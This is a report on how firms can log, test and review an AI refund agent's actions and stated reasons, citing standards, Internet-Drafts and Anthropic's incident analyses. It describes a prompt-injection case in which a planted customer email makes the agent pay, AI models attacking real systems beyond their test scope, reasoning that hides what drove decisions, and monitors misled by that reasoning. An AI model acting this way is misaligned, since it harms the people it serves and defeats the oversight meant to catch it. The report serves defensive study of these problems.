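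Sharif accepts self-written logs for agents with weak or no verified identity, but notes that they are weaker evidence. For other agents, the draft recommends that separate software write the records, such as a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The gateway copies each call, so the log shows the $140 the agent sent without relying on the agent's description. Only the agent can supply its reason, though, so the gateway can show what reason the agent gave and when, but not whether it was the real one.

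A gateway records only the traffic that goes through it. If the refund agent can also log in to the payment provider's site through a web browser, the gateway won't record what it does there. The retailer has to block that access or log it too.

The shop also has to decide what happens when logging fails. Tallam designs agent controls to "fail closed", so that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. Under this rule, the payment system would reject any refund without a matching record. A logging fault would then stop automatic refunds until staff fixed it, which a shop can tolerate. A hospital or a power company might reasonably let some actions go ahead even when logging fails.

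Sharif claims that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is true of the software, but the retailer's managers may have one after an expensive mistake. To address this, the draft suggests elsewhere that a compliance team or outside auditor run the unchangeable copy of the log, and that staff compare it with the everyday copy hourly or daily.

### How much to keep, and for how long

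Storing records costs little for an agent like this one. Sharif estimates up to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields. At that size, the invented retailer's 16,000 records a day would take up about 32 megabytes, or under 12 gigabytes a year. Full transcripts, at an assumed 100 kilobytes each, would add about 73 gigabytes a year, which still fits on an ordinary laptop. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning that full recording is impractically expensive may hold for a bank with many agents and suppliers, but it is a weak reason for a shop to record less. The larger burdens are reading the records and holding so much personal data.

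Given those sizes, it makes sense to keep the full text as well as the structured record, for at least a few months. A summary is quicker to read, but it includes only what seemed important to the writer at the time.

How long a company stores transcripts should depend on how long problems take to surface. Anthropic took six to eight months to find its January incident, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months might have had nothing left to search. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. Twelve months seems the better choice for any agent that handles money.

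Logs often disappear sooner than their owners expect. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes asking clients for logs after an incident. Many times, a client replied three days later that it couldn't find the logs or had never stored them. Some clients wrongly believed they were logging certain events. Wityak's cases involve employees using AI tools without permission, and the interview gives no count, but the same mistake is easy to make with an agent. A simple precaution is to pick one refund from 11 months earlier each month and try to answer all ten questions in the table from the log. Staff also need a way to stop automatic deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

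Rebuilding a lost log is a poor substitute for recording actions as they happen. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so an investigator can later work out which agent wrote what. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution to individual agents was only 21.5–24.5% accurate. The firm has to install the method before the log is lost, and the recovered text can't show whether an action complied with policy.

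Privacy is a reason to record less. A refund log contains names, addresses and photographs of people's homes, and customers sometimes explain that they were ill or bereaved. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but they don't resolve the conflict.

Careful redaction can settle part of it. Deleting card numbers protects customers but prevents a reviewer from noticing that 30 refunds went to the same card. Replacing each card number with its own code, used every time that card appears, keeps the pattern visible. The code should depend on a secret key, because a short value is easy to guess from an ordinary hash. Anyone could hash all 20,000 possible amounts up to $200 and look for a match.

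The remaining choice is who may read what. Most reviewers could work from the redacted record, while people in a few named roles could open the full transcript if they give a reason. The system should also log each time someone opens it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the invented retailer could treat these duties as a guide. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it. A firm that builds and uses its own agent can be both.

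| Article | Who must act | Duty in the Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
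| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release, under a written plan |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logging of events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that support the monitoring in Articles 26 and 72. It prescribes a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, the firm has to work out which events matter. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each model run and using drift detection as one way to monitor the system after release. Articles 12, 26 and 72 don't specify how often someone must read the logs.

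These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and others in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so the delay does not appear to cover it directly. But Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also delayed, so it probably has little practical effect before the new dates.

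Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to this law. It wrongly applies the list for biometric identification to every high-risk system, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which contains no such period. The draft is dated 19 August 2026 but still gives the old starting date.

Official standards may eventually give firms a better basis for deciding what to record. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging (Sharif wrongly describes it as covering life-cycle processes). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported on 5 June 2026 that it had just reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* also lists it as a final draft, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it at the next stage, "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left. Either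 listing may be out of date, so anyone relying on the standard should first check whether ISO has published it. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European counterpart, about six months before the first of the postponed duties begins.

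## Recording the agent's reasons and testing them

At the invented retailer, two customers report broken lamps on the same morning. Each attaches a photograph, and the agent refunds each of them $140. Apart from names, times and reference numbers, the payment records are identical. An intent log, which records the reason an agent gives for an action, shows that the agent reached the two payments in different ways:

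| | Refund A | Refund B |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay $140, photograph attached | Pay $140, photograph attached |
| Stated reason | Rule 4 allows refunds up to $200, and photograph 3 shows a broken base | The customer's email says the refunds team has already approved this claim |
| What a reviewer finds | The base is broken | Nobody approved the claim, and the photograph shows an undamaged lamp |

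The agent followed policy in refund A. In refund B it obeyed instructions that the customer had planted in an email, an attack called prompt injection. An agent can also misread a rule. If the agent had recorded the reason "no photograph needed below $200", the retailer would know that its $100 rule was unclear and could rewrite it. That would not prevent prompt injection, so the retailer needs to know which problem it has.

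Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat legibility as a separate requirement from keeping a good log. Legibility means that people can understand an agent's decisions as well as reconstruct its actions. Developers can easily promise legibility and build only the log. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) describes a reusable design for agents' audit trails and says that it must capture why the agent acted. The sample code saves the time, the session, the action's name and whether the action has started or failed, but has no field for a reason.

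### Four sources of a reason

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The human's instruction | What someone asked the agent to do | Whether the agent acted because of it |
| A declaration required before the action | What reason the agent gave before it knew the result | Whether the reason was true |
| The model's written reasoning | Which facts and options the model wrote about before acting | What influenced the model without appearing in the text |
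| An explanation requested afterwards | How the model answers that particular question | Whether the answer describes the original decision |

The agent writes all of these except the instruction, provided the logging software copies the instruction directly from the person who gave it. Written reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, is the text a model produces while it works through a task. It is usually longer and less tidy than a declaration and may contain doubts that a one-line reason leaves out.

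An explanation requested afterwards is the weakest evidence, because the answer depends heavily on the question. Anthropic's September report on the cybersecurity incidents describes a test of this, in which investigators cut a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected many replies. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When the investigators asked whether it was authorised to access the system, 75% of its replies were yes. They then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, and the answer on coverage was no every time.

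Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software package, acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of replies to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but the difference is a good reason to treat a model's later explanations as leads and check them against the log.

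### The Intent Declaration Primitive

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a common format for agents to declare their intent before acting. Like Sharif's log format, it is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, and the version of 10 June expires on 10 December 2026. The agent must submit the declaration in the same call that requests the action. Enforcement software checks that the declaration is complete, signs it and logs it before deciding whether to allow the action. The software rejects any request without a declaration.

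For refund A, the required fields might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The declaration, the run, the item acted on, the agent's permission and the step number | Declaration 7731, run 48213, order 90155, permission 12, step 7 |
| Requested action | The exact name of the action | PayRefund |
| Declared goal | What the action is for, in up to 500 characters, with an identifier | Goal 1: settle the damage claim on order 90155 |
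| Reasoning basis | A type from a fixed list, with an explanation of up to 1,000 characters | Rule-based: rule 4 allows up to $200, and photograph 3 shows a broken base |
| Confidence | The agent's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that the action is appropriate | 0.94 |
| Need for human judgement | None, recommended or required | None |
| Time | When the agent wrote the declaration | 12 May, 14:03:06 |

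The reasoning basis has six types: applying a rule, drawing an inference, following an instruction, gathering information, moving a larger task to its next stage and retrying something that failed. If the agent declared its reason for refund B honestly, the type would probably be "instruction". Sato requires a declaration of this type to identify the session or permission the instruction came from, and the customer's email has neither. A simple search for instructions without a valid source would find refund B without anyone reading the email.

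Optional fields link the declaration to a larger task or to earlier events, describe the situation the agent was reasoning in, restrict the use of the data for analysis, or hold extra information chosen by the firm. Another optional field can hide the declaration from ordinary auditors, which Sato allows for confidential material if the operator documents the restriction. Because the agent submits the form containing this field, the retailer's own software, not the agent, should set the field's value.

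The rule on retries is especially useful. An agent that tries again after a refusal must state what the software refused, what has changed since and why it expects a different result. The enforcing software counts the refusals itself. In Sato's example, a policy blocks a payment, the agent explains that the amount is over its limit and asks for a human decision, and the payment goes through after a person approves it. The log records these three steps in nine entries. The auditor in Nian and colleagues' example of the blocked email lacked this history.

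Sato also lets permission rules use the contents of a declaration, which is risky when only the agent supplies them. One sample rule lets an agent close a booking if its confidence is at least 0.8, although according to the draft, the software doesn't verify that number. The field for human judgement is safer because if the agent enters "required", the software holds the action until a person decides. Entering it by mistake wastes only some of that person's time. The retailer should let the agent's statements add checks but never remove them.

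The draft lets simple agents use a shorter form of declaration that leaves out the goal and the reason. The software then records the reason as "unspecified" and enters a confidence of 0.5, which the agent did not report. A firm can refuse this form for particular actions and should refuse it for payments. Otherwise, it could collect thousands of valid declarations that give no reason.

### What declaring first proves

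In a system that follows the draft, the agent declares its reason before acting. If the retailer discovers a forged receipt a week after paying, neither the agent nor a manager can replace that reason with a better one. According to Sato, this makes "ex-post fabrication of intent structurally impossible". That is true in this narrow sense, but the agent could have given a false or mistaken reason in the first place. According to the draft's security section, the declaration records the agent's stated intent and doesn't verify it.

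Even the narrow claim depends on where the enforcing software runs. At the lowest of the draft's three levels, the software can be a library inside the agent's own program, using a signing key that the application manages. Sato describes the protection against suppressed records at this level as "probabilistic". The next level puts the software and its key in a separate process that the agent can't reach, and the highest adds secure hardware.

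Sato says that an automatic check will detect an agent that acts against its declaration. After each action, the software compares the names of the declared action and the action that ran. If they differ by even one character, it stops the session until a person has investigated. Refunds A and B both pass because in each case the agent declared PayRefund and then ran it. The check could catch a software fault, or tampering between the declaration and the action. It doesn't compare the amount or the recipient, or assess whether the reason was good.

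The draft also overstates its legal value by presenting these declarations as the specification that satisfies Article 12 of the EU AI Act. That article does not require a record of an agent's reason for each action.

### A reason for every command

The retailer could, without waiting for a standard, change the agent's tools so that each one rejects a call unless the agent supplies a type and a one-sentence explanation. Four types would be enough to start with: finding something out, changing something, checking finished work and undoing a mistake.

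The type should describe the agent's purpose, because the command alone often doesn't reveal it. The agent might open an order before a refund to find out what the customer bought, and open it again afterwards to confirm that the payment went through. The commands are identical, but a reviewer would want to know if the agent never made the second check.

A fixed list of reasons also lets software detect contradictions. If the agent labels a call "finding something out" and the call sends money, the tool can reject it without any rules specific to refunds. Every "undoing a mistake" entry marks an error the agent noticed, so these entries are a good place for a reviewer to start.

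An agent that gives a plausible reason for a bad payment will pass these checks. Recording reasons also makes a busy agent write a lot of extra text, which needs little storage but takes time and money to produce. The retailer might therefore require full reasons only for steps where the agent pays, refuses or escalates.

### What hint tests show about written reasoning

A common test of written reasoning is to give the model a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question. They then randomly pick an option the model didn't choose and ask again, adding at the start that a Stanford professor thinks that option is the answer. If the model switches to it, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

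Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found that a model's written reasoning can omit information that changed its answer, as *Thought Branches* (2025) recounts. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's research for a similar conclusion. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the tests to reasoning models from several families and found large differences between them. In every family, models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. If the same holds for refund agents, an agent swayed by an insistent customer would be less likely to acknowledge it than one that used information it should not have had.

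For anyone designing a log, the most useful result in *Lie to Me* is the difference between the reasoning and the final answer:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The paper treats these figures as a rough guide because they come from a keyword search and these three models had the most extreme gaps. But the search method is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points. A firm that keeps only the explanation in the agent's final message could lose nearly every mention of what influenced the agent. Before choosing a model, a buyer should ask whether the supplier provides the full reasoning or only a summary.

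The same paper gives a reason not to rely on a single "faithfulness" score. An AI judge graded 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a second method, which combined keyword patterns with another AI model, gave 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most, by 43 points, on hints that tested whether the model would go along with the user's opinion. A vendor that advertises a score should therefore explain how it graded the reasoning.

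Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a person might hear a colleague's opinion, reread the rule because of it and find a sound reason to change their mind. Their explanation would be incomplete if it left out the colleague, but the rule would still be a real reason. The paper adds that a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so checking for mentions of the hint can fail faithful reasoning and pass unfaithful reasoning. Its experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The argument doesn't depend on model size, but the results may not carry over to larger models.

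Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use an AI model to score whether a person can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). Several leading models of the time scored highly on difficult tests. These scores help show whether reasoning is worth storing, but they don't establish that it caused the output, since a clear and complete justification could get full marks even if something else had driven the decision. The group says its method should complement, not replace, tests against deliberately evasive models.

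*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists as open questions how much readable reasoning is enough and whether models reason differently when they know someone is monitoring them. It adds that some designs do part of their reasoning in internal numerical states instead of words, which leaves less for a reviewer to read.

### How Anthropic altered the transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It based this claim on the models' written reasoning. In September, after further analysis, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

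In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation, even as real companies' security scanners installed its package. The investigators first tested whether the evidence was too hard to interpret by showing each tool result from the run, without context, to separate copies of the same model and asking whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly done so only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

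The investigators then changed the evidence at two points in the transcript: action 58, when the model was exploring which systems it could reach, and action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package. At each point they edited the previous result or inserted a new one. Some versions contained signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and others contained signs that it was fake. They had the model continue for five turns from each version, repeated this many times, and used an AI grader to judge whether it still acted outside its test environment.

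At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations, and signs of a real system raised that share to about 88%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74–89%, and again the evidence made no clear difference. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

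If the model had acted only because it thought nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. Its behaviour hardly changed, even though what it wrote changed a great deal, so the stated reason is a poor explanation.

The belief did matter, though. In a further version, the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original route for uploading the package, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Strong evidence had not stopped it before, which fits Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

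Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because it had already started, which a reviewer would not have expected from its stated reason. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder, and it never stopped without one.

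Opus 4.7's stated reason held up much better. The model had written that the company was real but that the exercise included it, which implied that it had permission. The investigators added evidence about each part of that reason separately:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
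| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected if the model already believed it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, so the assumption of permission seems to have driven its actions. That assumption was still wrong, so passing this test doesn't show that a stated reason is a good one.

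The edited transcripts in these experiments can't fully reproduce the original tests, and the models may have continued partly because the transcripts already contained harmful actions. Anthropic relied on AI graders and couldn't check all their verdicts by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single percentage. This is reasonable because a grader's mistakes should affect each version about equally.

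Anthropic also says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason, but in this case the company had taken the written reasoning at face value and reached a conclusion it later withdrew. The reruns helped correct that conclusion.

### Changing the condition a reason cites

The same method works on ordinary decisions. A reason such as "photograph 3 shows a broken base" implies that the agent would have decided differently if the base had been intact. The retailer can test this by copying the run, replacing the photograph and letting the agent decide again, in a test system with no connection to real payments or customers. Suppose it runs each version 100 times:

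| Photograph in the copy | Payments in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Original, showing the broken base | 96 |
| A different photograph of the same damage | 95 |
| The same lamp, undamaged | 93 |

In this invented result, the photograph barely affects the decision, whatever reason the agent recorded. If the last row had been 4 instead of 93, the recorded reason would be credible. The middle row is a control to check that swapping the file doesn't itself change the decision.

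The repetitions matter because a model's decision can vary between runs of the same case. The internal research model in Anthropic's third incident stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When the investigators reran that moment unchanged, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. A single rerun of a refund decision could be misleading in the same way.

An agent's recorded reason can be true even if removing the evidence it cites doesn't change the decision. If the customer also attached a courier's damage report, the agent might rightly pay without the photograph. The tester should then remove each piece of evidence separately and both together. *Thought Branches* suggests also rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning. This can show whether something affected how the model framed the problem at the start or how it weighed the evidence at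 the end. For the refund agent, it could show whether a planted email had determined the decision before the agent opened the photograph.

The test is better suited to reasons the agent gives often, and to disputed cases where a lot of money depends on whether the reason was real, because running hundreds of copies of every refund would be wasteful.

### Comparing each reason with the record

For everything else, a reviewer can check the reason against the log. The easiest check is to compare the reason with the action, and software can do most of this. If the agent cites rule 4, which covers refunds up to $200, for a $240 payment, either the reason or the payment is wrong. The same is true if the agent claims a supervisor's approval but the approval field contains "none".

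Next, a reviewer compares the reason with the evidence the agent had at the time. If the step times show that the agent opened the photograph it describes only after paying, or never opened it, the reason can't be right. If the agent opened it before paying, someone has to look at the photograph and judge whether the base is broken, preferably before reading what the agent wrote.

A reviewer should judge the agent's actions and the evidence before reading its reasoning, because a confident reason can mislead the reviewer, as happened to one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When the monitor was given Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The retailer should still let reviewers see the reasoning, since the monitor caught the internal research model's attack mainly because that model had recorded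 the harm in its reasoning. A firm that uses an AI reviewer can run it once with the reasoning and once without.

The last comparison, with the outcome, may have to wait days or weeks. If the customer returns the lamp and the warehouse finds it intact, the agent's account of the photograph needs to be checked again. The agent's reason may still have been sound, since a good forgery could fool a careful person. A refund can also turn out to be correct when the agent's reason was bad. If the lamp in refund B had really been broken, the retailer would have owed the customer the money, but the agent would still have been wrong to follow instructions from an email.

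A reason such as "Refund complies with policy", which would fit all 1,740 of the day's payments, is too vague to compare with anything. The retailer can require each reason to cite a rule number and at least one piece of evidence by its record number, and have software flag any that don't. Repetition alone isn't suspicious, because honest reasons for refunding broken lamps will look alike. Citing record numbers also helps keep customers' names and illnesses out of the intent log, and Sato's draft bans personal information from these descriptions.

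Any mismatch or empty stock phrase should go to a reviewer as a separate event, even when the payment was correct and the customer is happy. The reviewer should add their finding next to the agent's reason without changing the original wording, because correcting it would hide the fault from anyone who later looks for a pattern.

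## Reviewing logs on a schedule by a named role

Software can pick out refunds whose stated reason doesn't match the record, but a person still has to read them, along with some of the refunds that look normal. At the invented retailer, the whole review procedure could fit in a short table:

| Part | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | The refund quality analyst, with a customer service supervisor as deputy |
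| Time | Every day, including weekends, by 1 p.m., covering the day before |
| Records | Every payment that an AI reviewer flags (about 40), 50 random payments that it passed, and 10 random refusals |
| Questions | Six fixed questions, answered yes, no or can't tell |
| Written result | A review record with run numbers, findings, decisions and due dates |
| Check | An internal auditor confirms each month that the reviews took place |

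Reading 100 transcripts at two minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, a little under half of a working day. The analyst doesn't reread the 180 escalated cases because staff already decide them.

### Why a role with a deputy

Although somebody is always there to open a team inbox, nobody is late if Tuesday's log goes unread. Knight Capital's 97 emails also went to a group. When a single analyst is responsible for the review, a missing record is visible by 1 p.m. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, sets the card industry's rules for protecting card data. Its chapter on security testing warns that without formally assigned roles, staff may not know their duties and "critical activities may not occur". Log review is likely to carry the same risk.

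The review should belong to a role, so that it passes to the next analyst when the current one leaves. A deputy covers holidays and illness. If no review record exists by 1 p.m., the retailer's software can assign that day's review to the deputy and notify the head of refunds. The deputy should also do the review one day a week, so that any problem, such as a password that doesn't work, is found before an emergency. The retailer can keep using the inbox to receive alerts, as long as each alert then goes to one person.

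The agent's builder should not be its only reviewer. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions, mainly to prevent abuse. This advice appears in NIST's catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53).

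The more likely problem with a builder as reviewer is an honest blind spot. Before the July review, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the test machines could reach the internet. A reviewer who was sure the tests were sealed off could easily have mistaken a real company's website for part of the test. Builders also have some reason to prefer an explanation in which their system worked. They are still the best people to explain a strange step, so the analyst should record a finding first and then ask the builder about it. The builder shouldn't be able to close the finding alone.

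### What three established rules require

Security rules required log reviews long before AI agents. Of the three rules compared here, only PCI DSS sets a review interval, and only for some logs.

| Rule | How often | Who is responsible | What happens to findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, requirement 10.4 | Daily for listed systems; otherwise the firm decides through a risk analysis | 10.4 names no role | The firm must address exceptions and anomalies |
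| NIST SP 800-53, control AU-6 | The organisation decides | The organisation decides who receives the findings | Report them to the chosen people |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | "Regularly" | A security official is responsible for the procedures | Respond to suspected incidents and document them |

PCI DSS requires daily log reviews for all security events, systems that handle card data, other critical systems, and servers that perform security functions. Under the accompanying guidance, daily checks include weekends and holidays. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* lists print servers and stock control among the systems that might need less frequent review. A firm that sets its own interval must justify it in writing and revisit the analysis at least every 12 months.

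A "daily review" under PCI DSS may involve little reading by people. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to use automated tools for these reviews, and according to the guidance, manual review is difficult even for one or two systems. When a vendor says it reviews its logs daily, a buyer should ask how many records a person reads.

AU-6 requires each organisation to specify how often it reviews its logs, what activity it looks for and who receives the findings. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the text from NIST's catalogue as it stood in May 2026. The page does not set a review interval either, though it says the activity is subject to FedRAMP's separate rules on detecting vulnerabilities. An unofficial copy, myctrl.tools' *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*, lists a FedRAMP value of "at least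 weekly", but a firm should check the official rules before relying on it.

An organisation can also set a review frequency without giving a number. Tarleton State University's *AU-6* makes each system's custodians responsible for reading its logs and reporting to its owner or the chief information security officer. The roles are clear, but the custodians must review the logs "at a frequency appropriate for the level of risk". Unless another document specifies an interval in days or weeks, an auditor can't establish that a review is overdue.

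The HIPAA rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2021), requires procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity". The US Department of Health and Human Services says in *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) that the rule doesn't specify how often organisations should review audit reports, and that they have to consider their own risks and technology when deciding.

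In two cases reported by HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, routine audits of access logs found employees who had been looking at patients' records improperly for more than 12 months. Either the audits were too infrequent or the earlier ones missed the problem.

A fixed interval is easier to enforce, although using the same one for every system would waste time reviewing print server logs. Unlike a fixed schedule, AU-6 usefully requires the level of review to change when credible information shows that the risk has changed. For example, the invented retailer could read 100 randomly chosen payments a day instead of 50 for two weeks after its supplier changes the model.

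All three rules mainly concern security problems, such as intruders and misused accounts. The agent paid Refund B because of a false claim in a customer's email, but it used the correct payment system and its own credential, so a security review could easily pass the refund. A firm can therefore comply with all three rules without ever checking whether its agent makes good decisions.

### What a random sample can find

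A random sample works well for common faults. If the refund agent misapplies a rule in 10% of payments, a reviewer who reads 50 a day for a month will usually estimate that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

It works badly for rare ones, as the six bad runs that Anthropic found among 141,006 illustrate. If someone reads n records chosen at random from N, and K of the N are bad, the chance of reading at least one bad record is approximately:

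> 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Each bad record has an n/N chance of being in the sample, so the chance of reading at least one of K bad records is 1 − (1 − n/N)^K. For a sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, with six bad records among them all, that chance is 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6, or about 4%.

Solving the same formula for n gives the sample needed for a 95% chance:

> n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) = 141,006 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 55,400

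Even that sample would probably miss at least one incident. The six runs came from three incidents, one with four runs and two with one run each. To learn of all three, the reader has to draw both single runs and at least one of the four.

| Runs read at random | Share of all runs | Chance of at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | Almost zero |
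| 15,400 | 11% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% | 13% |

Reviewing 55,400 runs at two minutes each would take about 1,850 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Reading these transcripts properly would take far longer.

When a random sample contains no bad records, the "rule of three" gives a limit on how common they might still be. Suppose a share p of all records is bad. The chance that n random records are all good is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

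> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true share were above 3/n, a clean sample would happen less than 5% of the time.

For the invented retailer, 50 clean payments give a limit of 3/50, or 6%, which still allows about 104 bad payments in the day's 1,740. After a month in which all 1,500 payments checked are clean, the limit falls to 0.2%, or about 104 bad payments in the month's 52,200. These limits assume that the analyst recognises every bad payment, and they double if the analyst recognises only half.

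A fault that repeats is much easier to find than one that happens once. If the agent pays five forged claims a day, a random sample of 50 of that day's payments has a 14% chance of including at least one, so the analyst should find one after about a week on average. Reading 350 payments once a week would take the same time and give the same overall chance of finding one, but the analyst would often find it days later. A single bad payment has only a 3% chance of being in that day's sample and can't be picked later, because the analyst reads only the previous day's records. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single fault such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

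### Choosing records by risk

A reviewer can improve those odds by choosing records that look unusual or in which a mistake would be serious. For the refund agent, these might be payments just below $200, several refunds to one card, or any message to someone other than the customer.

*Complete PCI DSS Log Review Procedures* (Chuvakin, 2010) gives reviewers of ordinary software logs a simple rule: investigate any type of message that has never appeared before. If it is harmless, the reviewer adds it to the list of normal messages. An agent constantly writes new sentences, so the retailer would have to apply the rule to something more stable, such as tool names, web domains and rule numbers. For example, the first time the refund agent opens an outside website, the reviewer should find out why.

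A rule of this kind that selected runs with thousands of outside connections or newly created accounts would have put two of Anthropic's incidents in front of a reviewer. In one, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets while looking for a way in. In the other, it tried to get a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one and used the new address to register an account on a public software registry. Such a rule is easier to write now that the incidents are known.

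Risk-based selection misses problems that nobody thought to list as risks. For example, it would miss a forged receipt for an $80 kettle if the amount, tool and recipient all looked normal. Customers may also learn the rules. If the retailer always checks claims above $150, it can expect more claims for $149. The selected cases also cannot provide an overall error rate. If 12 of 40 suspicious payments are bad, the 30% error rate applies only to suspicious payments.

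Srikumar and Nguyen sensibly recommend monitoring agents more heavily when the stakes are higher, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings. Their other model comes from network monitoring, which samples perhaps one in every 1,000 packets of data. Sampling at that rate is a weak way to look for rare misconduct, though it can work for measuring traffic. Reading one in 1,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of the six.

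### Having another model read everything

Software can check all 2,000 requests. Fixed rules should come first because they take little computing power and are predictable. A program can confirm without AI that every damage payment above $100 has a photograph attached. A person or another model must judge whether the photograph shows a broken lamp.

The computing required needn't rule out scheduled log review. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed by its classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. Those percentages measure only computing, though, and a light first check can discard a bad case before it reaches the better one.

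A model that reads every record may make the same mistake on all of them. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors passed almost all of Mythos 5's actions when it could also read the model's reasoning. The email that fooled the refund agent could fool an AI reviewer too, especially if both use the same model.

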